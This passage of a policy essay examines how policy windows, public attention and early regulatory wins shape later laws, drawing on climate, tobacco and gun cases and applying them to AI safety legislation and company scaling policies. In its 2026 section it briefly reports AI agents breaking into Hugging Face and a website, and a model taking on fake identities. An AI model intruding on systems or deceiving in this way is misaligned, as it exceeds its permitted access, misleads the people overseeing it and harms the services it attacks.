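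The participants also gave up nothing by supporting a tax, whereas a legislator who supports one may lose donors or face a primary challenge. Malhotra and colleagues surveyed real officials, but answering a survey doesn't expose officials to lobbying or opponents' advertisements. A hypothetical law also can't create an agency or lead a company to set up a compliance department, which are among the ways an actual law changes later politics.

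A null result in a survey can mislead for the same reason. A survey experiment in Ontario in 2010 would probably have found little backlash against wind power, but Stokes found a backlash in how people living near turbines voted in 2011.

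## Research on political attention and timing

An influential advocate can still get nothing passed, because officials can deal with only a few problems at once and may be busy with others. In the model of a single campaign, a surge of attention raises *p*, the chance of winning, even if the group's reputation hasn't changed.

A run of wins is easy to misread. If two AI laws pass in the same year, the first may have helped the second, or a single scare may have led to both.

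### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. Signé (2026) explains in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that the problem stream is where people come to see something as a problem, the policy stream is where experts develop proposals, and the politics stream covers elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when all three come together. A crisis or a change of government can open one.

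Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarises Kingdon's reasons for why policy windows close. The crisis may pass, a key person may leave, or people may fail to agree on a single proposal. A window also closes when the problem seems fixed, so a weak first law could end the chance of passing a strong one.

But Kingdon also described spillovers, where a win on one subject makes a policy window on a similar subject more likely. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, politicians saw that the formula worked, and Congress did much the same for trucking and railways in 1980. Kingdon's account suggests that a win can help progress on similar subjects but slow further progress on the same one. For example, a law protecting children from chatbots might make a law on frontier developers easier to pass, while a weak law on frontier developers might delay a better one.

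Kingdon's theory is hard to test because researchers usually identify a window after a policy has passed, and can explain any failure by saying that the window was closed. The idea of political capital has the same problem. Signé describes a more specific 2015 version of Kingdon's theory by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, which separates an "agenda window", which produces a proposal, from a "decision window", when politicians adopt it. Vetoes and party numbers matter mostly in the decision window.

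### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tracked news coverage and congressional hearings on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking over several decades. They found long periods of little change broken by short bursts of major change. In the quiet periods, a small group of institutions controlled both how people understood an issue and who could decide it. Change came when outsiders found another place to make their case.

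In the 1950s, one congressional committee and one agency ran American nuclear policy, and the press was enthusiastic. Critics later took their objections to courts, state regulators and other committees. The industry's decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the turning point. Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors in 1978.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues later found a similar pattern in federal spending since 1947. Most yearly changes were small, but very large ones were far more common than they would be under a bell curve. This is good evidence that bursts happen, but it doesn't help much with predicting them. DeGolia (2014) considers this research a strong argument against anyone who claims to know which policies Congress will act on, and when.

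A law passed in a burst may leave behind an agency and a set of rules that hardly change for decades. That helps advocates who want to keep what they won, but not those who hoped to improve it later. This pattern fits the lobbying data, in which modest changes didn't lead to significant ones. It also gives advocates a reason to ask for a lot while a burst lasts, contrary to Weick's advice to start small.

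### How public alarm fades

Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that most public concern about domestic problems goes through five stages. First, experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. Second, a dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Third, they gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Fourth, many become discouraged or bored, and another problem draws their attention. Fifth, the original problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

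Downs thought this happens to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting. AI risk fits the first two descriptions fairly well. It fits the third less well because companies keep releasing more capable models.

Downs also noted that agencies and programmes created while the public is alarmed usually survive the cycle, so a problem that has been through it gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered. He based the theory on his own observations. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation.

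Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas they could compare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. That figure is probably too high, because their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" runs to the middle of 1982. When their counts are divided by the number of years in each period, welfare still had about twice as many changes per year after its 1960s peak as before it, but transportation had somewhat fewer after its peak.

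After a peak in attention, the government more often replaced organisations than abolished them outright. This supports the idea that a policy win during a period of alarm can last, though Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that a reorganisation may leave policy unchanged. An agency that Congress repeatedly reorganises is still on the agenda but may not be getting stronger.

### Disasters and who is ready for them

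A focusing event is a sudden event, such as an accident, that draws attention to a problem. In the 1990s Thomas Birkland compared what happened in Congress and the news after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Signé, Birkland found that whether such an event opens a policy window depends on how clear the causes and harms are, whether people already care about the subject, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

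Birkland found that earthquakes and hurricanes led to different discussions. Congress had set up a national earthquake programme in 1977, which supported a community of scientists and engineers who could argue for safer building after each new earthquake. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and hearings after them dealt mostly with relief. This is some of the better evidence that an early law can help with later ones.

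The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The spill broke the deadlock, and in August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep their stricter rules. Congress had already worked out much of the law's content in earlier bills. Those bills had all failed, so a group can prepare for a later opportunity without winning first.

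### The public as a thermostat

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public behaves like a thermostat. People have some level of policy in mind, and they ask for more when the government provides less than that and for less when it provides more. As an equation,

*R* = *P\** − *P*

where *P\** is the amount of policy people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is how much more they ask for. If *P\** stays the same, each new law reduces demand for the next one.

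Wlezien tested this with surveys that had asked Americans since the early 1970s whether the government spent too much or too little in various areas. Support for more spending tended to fall after spending rose, most clearly on defence. More than half of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence in 1980, but fewer than one in five thought so by the middle of the decade, after Ronald Reagan's large increases. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found similar reactions in Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). The reactions were weaker where several levels of government shared responsibility, probably because people found it harder to tell what the government was doing.

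This effect differs from crowding out, which accurate information about the smaller measure can reverse. A thermostatic public may understand the new law and already have most of what it wanted. If the public wants moderate rules for AI companies and advocates want strict ones, public opinion will help the advocates until the rules are moderate and may then turn against the advocates.

In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021), Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues found thermostatic opinion mainly on issues where the parties have long disagreed about how much government should do. On equality for women and gay people, opinion instead moved steadily in one direction as policy changed. AI regulation seems closer to the first group because it concerns how far the government should control business, and it would fit that group better if the parties took opposite sides.

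The perceived risk from AI is also rising, which raises *P\**. Suppose the public wants 5 units of regulation and has 2, so it demands 3 more. A law adds one unit, and demand falls to 2. Then a series of incidents convinces people that they need 7 units, and demand rises to 4. Demand would have reached 5 without the law, but someone comparing polls from before and after might conclude that the law had increased it from 3 to 4.

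Nobody appears to have tested the thermostatic model on AI safety laws. The effect it predicts is probably small so far, because Congress has passed no major law on frontier AI and most people may not have noticed the state laws. The effect could matter more after a well-publicised federal law, especially if a few quiet years followed.

### The first opening, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later Britain held its summit on AI safety. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organised three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" during the 2023–24 Congress. Congress then paid little attention to AI until 2026. The forums had made AI an issue but had not produced a proposal that both parties would pass, which is one of the reasons Kingdon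 gives for a policy window closing.

In December 2024, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Advocates had tried to regulate dangers that didn't exist yet, so companies would bear the costs immediately while the benefits came later. To justify this, advocates described frightening scenarios, which led some officials to expect AI-assisted bioweapons sooner than the evidence warranted. When later research suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility. California's SB 1047 failed, and its opponents now knew each other and had tested their arguments.

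Leicht doubted that all this work had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. Leicht thought advocates would have done better to use the window to build and protect government AI safety institutes, which met much less resistance than regulation and could advise officials when the next window opened. This advice assumes that another window would open, and Leicht accepted that advocates who saw 2023 as their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

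The summit series shows how quickly interest in AI safety fell. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone points out that Britain's "AI Safety Summit" had become France's "AI Action Summit" by the time Vance spoke there in February 2025. Whittlestone's possible explanations include new governments, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. None of these requires advocates to have used up their influence, so interest could have fallen even if they had avoided every policy fight in 2023.

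Interest did not fall everywhere. At a House hearing in June 2025, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to warn about AI escaping human control, though his main concern was China (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, calling artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, and the Republican Dusty Johnson saying the hearing had probably scared many committee members.

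### The alarms of 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because it considered the model too powerful. According to Raw Story, this decision finally got Congress's attention. More serious events followed in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Reuters revealed that others had earlier taken over a German website.

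Congress's immediate response to the Hugging Face attack was weak. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported on 4 September that several members had asked for hearings on the attack, but their requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". The House had six weeks of sessions left in the year, only one of them before the November elections. Members were also dealing with a budget bill, the Iran war and ethics scandals.

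A week later the mood had changed. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". This fits Birkland's view that an event needs clear causes and harms. An engineer's warning that the company's work might kill people is easier for voters to understand than a swarm of agents breaking into a website. But the Senate also returned from its recess on 14 September, which may explain some of the change.

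The incidents mostly helped bills that already existed. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used them to demand a vote on their bill for federal evaluation of AI systems, which they had introduced a year earlier. Two other existing bipartisan bills also drew renewed interest: one to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and the Frontier Act, a comprehensive bill from Trahan and Obernolte. The new efforts Solender describes were a caucus on small AI businesses and a proposal for a select committee. Members had already introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, so there were many others to choose from.

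On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development, which went much further than most proposals. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to support an outright ban. His announcement came a few days before the insiders' warnings, so they can't have prompted it, but the summer's incidents may have.

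The people who could schedule a vote or sign a law were not persuaded. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach while Trump remained opposed to regulation. In Herweg's terms, the agenda window had opened without a decision window.

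### How many members and voters care

Attention in Congress seems to have grown even while the White House was uninterested, though counts of interested members are rough. According to a tracker from the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, 40 current members had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. That is about 7 percent of Congress.

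*What Washington Says About AGI* found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. Some, such as the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried about losing a race to China and didn't discuss existential risk. The count found no clear split by ideology, but it used language models to find and score public statements, a method its author admits is noisy. Neither count includes private worries. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Min describes a quiet gathering in 2026 where the Republican Eli Crane asked experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

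Polls on how much voters care depend heavily on the question:

| Poll (2026) | Asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, June | Top two issues for US voters | 6% included AI |
| Public First, June | Top concerns for the next five years, in 15 countries | Just over a third included AI development |
| Semafor, September | Speed of AI development | Half of US voters said too fast |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Whether Trump's administration and Congress take AI risks seriously enough | Most US voters said no |

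In the poll by the online magazine The Argument, a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but didn't rank AI as an important issue. Public First's much higher figure, reported by GZERO Media, doesn't show that salience was rising, because it comes from a question about the future that covered many countries. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) and Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) describe the two autumn polls, which asked only about AI and didn't make people weigh it against the cost of living. A senator could believe all four polls and still expect to lose few votes by ignoring AI safety.

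Public attention may also influence Congress more on some AI topics than on others. Signé describes a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, which found that discussion of AI on social media led policymakers to pay more attention to AI in general. Among specific topics, this held for AI's economic effects but not for its ethical implications. If safety resembles ethics in this respect, advocates might have more success if they wait until voters worry about jobs, although the resulting laws might then address jobs instead of safety.

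### Did events or earlier wins open the windows?

ChatGPT, Mythos and the agents' break-ins all drew politicians' attention to AI, and none of them was a policy win. That counts against the idea that advocates can open the next policy window by passing a small law now. But there have been only a few such windows, and states were passing AI laws during the same years, so those laws may have contributed.

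Earlier wins may still affect what happens after an event. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, came out of the 2023 opening. It produced one of the summer's alarming reports, which found an Anthropic model taking on several fake identities. An early win therefore helped create the evidence for a later alarm, which is what Leicht had hoped such institutions would do. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack though no law required it, so a government institute isn't the only possible source of expertise.

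The text of the leading bills didn't depend on earlier federal wins either. Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill ready in September 2026 because they had already written one that failed to pass. This supports Whittlestone's advice to prepare proposals for when governments become interested. Drafting a bill and finding sponsors from both parties takes work, but it uses much less goodwill than forcing a vote that the group expects to lose.

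Congress hasn't passed any of the prepared bills, so it is harder to tell whether they determine what eventually passes. Opponents also prepare proposals, and an incident that frightens members about AI could lead them to fund a race with China or pass a weak law that overrides state laws, if those are the proposals that are ready.

In arguing for waiting, Leicht understates the trade-off between gathering stronger evidence and acting while the government is receptive. Further openings did come, and by 2026 advocates could point to actual break-ins instead of hypothetical ones. But Trump dismissed that evidence and was unwilling to act on AI safety, as the Biden administration had been willing to do in 2023.

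## Regulation in steps: climate, tobacco and guns

When a policy window opens, advocates still have to choose how much to ask for. Some recommend sequencing, which means ordering measures so that earlier ones make later ones easier. Climate researchers have developed this idea furthest and have some evidence that it works. American tobacco and gun laws are harder cases for it, because one of the first tobacco laws shielded the industry it regulated, and a major gun law expired after ten years with nothing to replace it.

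### Climate: subsidies before carbon prices

Many economists think the cheapest way to cut emissions is a carbon price, meaning a tax on emissions or a market in permits to emit. A carbon price is hard to pass because a few well-organised companies pay most of the cost, while the benefits are shared so widely that each person gains only a little. In 2015 Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Science* that governments should start by supporting clean energy, because the companies that benefit will then lobby for stricter policy.

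Grist's *Want a global carbon price* reports their main evidence, which is that nearly two-thirds of 54 jurisdictions that had adopted a carbon price before 2013 had first either required the use of renewable power or guaranteed a price for it. In E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*, Meckling suggests that some ambitious climate programmes may have failed because they lacked such earlier policies, and co-author Nina Kelsey points to the failed plans for carbon markets in Australia and at the US federal level.

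The count leaves out places that supported clean energy but didn't go on to adopt a carbon price. By 2013 about 30 US states required utilities to supply renewable power, but only ten had a carbon price. Early support may have helped those ten, but it didn't make a carbon price likely within a few years.

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) lists four barriers to strict climate policy: high costs, opponents who are better organised than supporters, weak institutions, and free riding, where one country pays to cut emissions and others share the benefit. It argues that an early measure can help a later one if it lowers one of these barriers without raising another.

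Germany is one of their two main examples. In 2000, solar power there needed a subsidy of around €500 per megawatt-hour. A law passed that year guaranteed renewable producers a fixed price for many years, which gave them a protected market while they learned to build more cheaply. Costs fell steeply, and the new manufacturers and investors became a political force in favour of the policy. In 2002, the environment ministry took over renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had mainly promoted established industries, and built up its own expertise. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20 to 30 percent, then added a target of at least 80 percent by 2050.

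The policy also created opponents. The surcharge that paid for it rose from about €36 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €53 in 2013 and drew severe public criticism. The government responded by moving from fixed prices towards auctions. By 2016 it had also wholly or partly exempted more than 2,100 companies from the surcharge, which together used about a quarter of the country's electricity. Germany therefore kept support for the policy partly by exempting its most powerful opponents, which left everyone else to pay more.

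In California, utilities and renewable energy companies helped defeat a 2010 ballot initiative that would have effectively repealed the state's climate rules. Decades of energy policy had given them a reason to defend those rules. This is better evidence for sequencing than the count of 54 jurisdictions, because companies that gained from early measures defended later ones. But Pahle and colleagues acknowledge that proving one policy caused the next is very hard. They also warn of "bad" lock-in, where companies that depend on a subsidy resist replacing it with something better.

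### Do keen countries just do everything sooner?

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked for the same order across large emitters. They sorted climate policies into eight types, such as regulation, subsidies and research funding, and studied 15 countries that had a national carbon price by 2020. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of them, compared with about two if the order had been random.

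Five of the 15 joined the same European carbon market, so the number of independent cases is closer to 11. The wait for a carbon price also varied. The other measures preceded it by an average of about 5 years in the European Union countries, 13 in Japan and 18 in Canada.

Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had also adopted more climate policies beforehand than countries that didn't. On a 48-point scale that counts each type of policy separately in each of six sectors, the adopters scored about 11 points higher on average.

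One objection is that countries keen on climate policy do everything sooner. Suppose a keen country passes its easy measures in 2000 and a carbon price in 2005, while a reluctant country passes the same measures in 2010 and 2020. In 2005 the keen country will have more policies and a carbon price, even if the early measures did nothing to help the carbon price pass. The order in which countries adopt the measures doesn't rule this out, since most governments would leave the most contested measure until last anyway.

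Linsenmeier and colleagues found some support for the objection. The link between earlier policies and carbon pricing became weaker and less statistically significant when they accounted for characteristics such as income, education and corruption, so they don't treat it as necessarily causal. Some governments may also have planned a carbon price from the start and passed subsidies to prepare for it. Sequencing would still have worked in those countries, but only for a government that already wanted the final measure.

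The data also left out several pioneers, including Finland and Sweden, which taxed carbon in the early 1990s, when few countries had any climate policy. So a long series of smaller steps can't be necessary everywhere. More recent adopters seem to have needed fewer earlier policies, perhaps because clean technology had become cheaper and they could copy other countries.

Introducing a carbon price after other climate policies doesn't guarantee that it will last. Canada began charging households for the carbon in their fuel in 2019, after many years of other measures, and dropped the charge in 2025, though it kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it.

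### Tobacco: a warning label that protected the industry

In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a serious enough health hazard to require action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then wrote a rule requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states also moved to regulate labels and advertising.

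The tobacco industry responded by asking Congress for a mild labelling law to avoid control by the FTC. EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels* describes this as the strategy of the industry's lobbyist Earle Clements, a former senator. The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, wrote to a leading senator in May 1965 to ask that Congress leave the commission free to act, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Cigarette labeling*.

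Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act that July. Packs had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The act also stopped federal agencies and states from requiring any other health statement on packs or, until July 1969, any health warning in advertisements. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) that Congress had effectively adopted half of the FTC's rule.

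Public health advocates had won their first national tobacco law but lost a stronger rule that an agency had already written. The historian Allan Brandt told the journalist Jordan Friedman that the new regulations "were very weak", though they showed that the political system could regulate a very powerful industry. Brandt also said that getting Congress to override agencies became the industry's overall strategy.

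The limit on advertising rules was due to expire in July 1969, which helped the advocates. As the date approached, the FTC revived its proposal for warnings in advertisements, the broadcasting regulator proposed banning cigarette commercials, and California's state senate voted to ban all cigarette advertising. The industry needed Congress again, but this time Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television and changed the label to say that smoking "is dangerous". It also made the FTC wait until 1971 to act on advertising, and in 1972 the commission extended the warning to print advertisements.

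But the 1969 law also took more power from the states. The 1965 wording had only stopped governments from requiring particular "statements". The new wording barred any state "requirement or prohibition" on cigarette advertising or promotion that was based on smoking and health. In 2001 the Supreme Court used this wording to strike down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) explains.

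The companies also used the labelling laws as a defence in court, which few people seem to have expected in the 1960s. Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. The companies argued that Congress had decided what warnings smokers should get, so a state court couldn't make them pay damages for failing to give better ones. They appear to have used this defence for the first time in her case, 18 years after the first labelling law. A federal appeals court accepted it in 1986, and four others soon took a similar view.

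The Supreme Court narrowed the defence in 1992. It ruled that the 1965 law had never prevented smokers from suing for damages, but that the broader 1969 wording blocked claims that advertisements after that date should have carried clearer warnings or that advertising had undermined the official warning. Smokers could still sue companies for lying about the dangers, breaking promises made in advertisements, or conspiring to hide the evidence. But for six years lower courts had given the companies more protection than Congress had written into the law, giving smokers good reason not to sue during that time.

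Preemption can therefore deprive advocates of more than the rules it was meant to block. A few words about who may impose which requirements can affect lawsuits decades later, in ways the law's negotiators may not foresee. Advocates who accept a weak federal AI law would need to read its preemption clause at least as carefully as its safety requirements.

### Smoking bans from below

The federal laws left states and cities free to restrict smoking in public places. Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012) report in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* that 3,292 municipalities had restricted smoking in at least some public places or workplaces by 2001. No state had passed a comprehensive smoke-free law by then, but more than half have done so since.

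Local campaigns suited the advocates because the tobacco industry found city councils harder to influence than state legislatures. The industry therefore lobbied states to stop cities from passing stronger rules, often soon after the first city in a state had acted. By the end of 2001, 18 states had laws blocking stronger local rules. These states averaged 35 local smoking laws each, compared with 81 in the others, although the numbers varied so much that the gap could be due to chance.

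Smokers in the 18 states were also less likely to support smoke-free places. Mowery and colleagues suggest that local debates and living under smoking bans had made smokers in other states more supportive. This is plausible, but states where people dislike smoking rules may also be more likely to block local ones. Advocates later got some preemption laws reversed. Delaware repealed its preemption of local smoking rules in 2002, and eight other states had fully or partly repealed theirs by the end of 2011.

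*Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) is the best test of whether local wins led to larger ones. It covers three kinds of antismoking law in all 50 states from 1975 to 2000. Local laws could produce a "snowball effect" by showing state legislators that a policy was popular and workable. They could also act as a "pressure valve", because the people who most wanted a smoking ban would already have one and might stop campaigning.

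Averaged across all states, local laws had no detectable effect on state ones. The effect ran in opposite directions in different states, depending largely on how professional the legislature was. The table gives the estimated chance that a state would restrict smoking in restaurants in any given year.

| Legislators' yearly salary | No residents covered by local rules | Half of residents covered |
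|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near 0% |
| $35,000 | About 2.5% | About 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Well-paid legislators tend to have larger staffs and longer sessions, so they have time to learn from cities. They are also more likely to seek higher office and look for popular ideas. Part-time legislators may be glad to treat the problem as solved.

Health groups made a similar difference. Local laws made a state law more likely where these groups were among the state's ten most influential lobbies, and less likely where they weren't in the top 20. But when Shipan and Volden tested each kind of law separately, this result was clear only for rules against selling cigarettes outside their original packs.

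These findings are some of the best support for the compounding view, but a local win helps at the next level only if someone there is ready to use it. If an advocacy group puts all its effort into a city or state and has nobody working on the next legislature, its win may only reduce the pressure for action there.

State AI laws might encourage a federal law, because members of Congress are full-time legislators with large staffs. But the study only covers how states respond to cities, and Congress may not respond to states in the same way. A federal law might also be one that the industry wants, as the 1965 law was.

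### Guns: two national wins and a lost election

In *Disarmed* (2006), the political scientist Kristin Goss asked why the United States had never had a lasting mass movement for gun control, even though most Americans supported stricter laws. Goss blamed a lack of money from outside patrons, a tendency to discuss guns as a matter of crime policy instead of personal harm, and the goals of leading gun control groups, which had sought sweeping national laws since the 1970s. Campaigners against smoking and abortion had more often pursued modest measures and fought at the local and state level, which gave ordinary people something to do and victories to celebrate.

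Gun control groups had a reason to pursue a national strategy. A gun bought in one state can easily reach another, while a smoking ban protects people in one restaurant even if the next town has no ban. A local strategy also might not have worked for long. After Morton Grove, Illinois, banned handguns in 1981, gun rights groups persuaded most states to prevent cities from passing their own gun laws. The tobacco industry did much the same, but by then antismoking groups had supporters in hundreds of towns who could fight back.

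The Brady Act, the gun control movement's first big national win in decades, was fairly modest. It made buyers wait up to five business days for a background check before a licensed dealer could sell them a handgun. It was named after President Reagan's press secretary James Brady, whom a gunman badly wounded in 1981. Supporters introduced the bill in 1987, and President Clinton signed it in November 1993.

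The second win came less than ten months later. In September 1994 Clinton signed a crime bill that included a ban on making or selling many semi-automatic "assault weapons" and magazines holding more than ten rounds. The ban had passed the House in May by 216 to 214. To get it through, supporters had accepted that it would expire after ten years. It also let people keep and resell the weapons they already owned.

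That November, Democrats won 54 fewer House seats than in the previous election and lost control of the House for the first time in 40 years. Clinton said afterwards that 20 members had lost their seats because of the fight over the ban. If he was right, the fight also decided control of the House, because Republicans won 230 of the 435 seats and would have had only 210 without those 20.

Clinton's figure is probably too high. Only 34 Democratic incumbents lost, so his figure would mean a single issue decided more than half of their races. Voters were also angry about a tax increase and a failed health care plan, and many southern Democrats had retired from districts that were already turning Republican. *The Perils of Presidential Support* (1996), by David Brady, John Cogan and colleagues, found that Democrats who had backed Clinton's programme suffered for it in conservative districts.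 But members who voted for the ban had often voted for the tax increase too, so it is hard to say how many votes the ban alone lost them, though it could easily have decided close rural races.

Democrats' beliefs about the election may have mattered more than the true number of seats lost over guns. The president had publicly credited the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun rights group, with unseating members of his own party. Many Democrats then avoided the issue, especially after Al Gore lost several states with many gun owners in 2000. The gun control movement had won the law, but its opponents gained the stronger reputation, so the compounding that Hubinger describes worked in their favor.

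The assault weapons ban expired in September 2004. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, and that March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add the renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The NRA then turned against the whole bill, which failed 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal.

The ban's supporters had little evidence that it had worked. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper found that any effect on gun violence was probably small and perhaps too small to measure reliably. Assault weapons were used in only about 2 to 8 percent of gun crimes before the ban, and millions of large magazines remained legal after it. So the concessions that helped the ban pass also made it hard to defend ten years later.

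The Brady Act lasted, and in 1998 a computerised check run by the FBI replaced its waiting period, as Congress had planned. After a mass shooting at Virginia Tech in 2007, Congress passed a law to improve the records behind these checks, with the NRA's support. In 2022 Congress added closer checks on buyers under 21. These changes extended an early win, but they were small and took many years, and federal law still doesn't require checks for most private sales between individuals.

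### Stakes, ceilings and expiry dates

The table compares the laws on three features that seem to have shaped what happened next.

| Early measure | Who gained a stake in keeping it | Did it leave room for stronger rules? | Could it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German renewable energy law, 2000 | Manufacturers, investors and a ministry | Yes | No |
| US cigarette label law, 1965 | Mainly the cigarette companies | Not on packs, and in advertising only after 1969 | Only its limit on advertising rules |
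| Local smoking rules | Residents and health groups | Yes, unless the state blocked them | Usually not |
| Brady Act, 1993 | The FBI office that runs the checks | Yes | Only the waiting period |
| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | Almost nobody with money or organisation | Yes | Yes, after ten years |

A law can have powerful defenders because it protects companies from stricter rules, as the cigarette label law did. If AI companies came to defend a first AI law, advocates would have to work out whether the companies valued its safety requirements or its limits on regulation by other governments.

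An expiry date favours whoever would gain if Congress did nothing. The assault weapons ban had one, so opponents of the ban only had to block a renewal. Congress's 1965 limit on regulating cigarette advertising also had one, so the industry had to come back and bargain. Advocates who can't keep preemption out of an AI law therefore have good reason to demand that the preemption expire while the safety rules stay in force.

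The gun laws also show that a measure can leave plenty of room for stronger rules and still not lead Congress to pass them. The 1994 ban let states go further, and several did. But in Congress, gun owners met all three conditions that Patashnik thinks produce a backlash, and the ban gave no comparable group a reason to fight for it.

Three cases can't show how often early wins help. People remember these ones because their outcomes were dramatic, and a different selection could leave a different impression. The cases also differ from AI in ways that have little to do with the order in which laws were passed. Millions of Americans own guns and many vote on the issue, whereas few voters are personally attached to the right to train an AI model without testing it. Clean energy companies sell a product that replaces fossil fuels, but no industry of similar size sells AI safety.

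All of the successful sequences were also slow. Germany took about a decade to get from its first generous subsidies to its 2050 target. Cities restricted smoking for more than 25 years before a state passed a comprehensive ban, and the 2022 gun law came almost 29 years after the Brady Act. An advocate who expects governments to settle the main rules for advanced AI within a few years would need the first law to produce new allies much faster than any of these earlier policies did.

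## AI companies' safety policies as a first step

A company can adopt a rule much faster than a legislature can pass one, so in 2023 some AI safety researchers asked AI companies to publish responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In an RSP, a company promises to strengthen its safeguards or halt development if its models show dangerous capabilities. The researchers hoped governments would later turn these commitments into law. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within eight months.

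Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR and later joined Anthropic, calls the promises "if-then commitments" in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have strong protections against misuse and theft. If the protections aren't ready, the company delays the model. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and more capable models had to meet higher levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what models that capable would require.

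### What people expected in 2023

Hubinger had joined Anthropic by then and helped draft its policy. *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) repeated the argument that winners gain influence and presented RSPs as early wins to build on. Companies would promise to stop training more capable models when tests found certain capabilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets. Governments would see the system in place and make it compulsory. By the time models might be able to seize control from people, researchers would know how to check what was happening inside them, and the law would require that check.

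Hubinger thought governments find it easy to act when most of an industry follows a standard and a few companies don't. He also thought companies would accept strict conditions on future models more readily than limits on what they were already selling. That made the promises easier to get, but a promise that doesn't restrict a company at first is weak evidence of what the company will do once the restrictions apply.

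Paul Christiano, another researcher who worked on the idea, also expected RSPs to make regulation easier. They would give officials working practices to copy, build momentum, and make it more respectable to argue that AI needs serious precautions. Christiano didn't consider RSPs a substitute for law, and would have had significant reservations about them if they made laws harder to pass. Where Christiano had promoted them, the likely alternative was less action.

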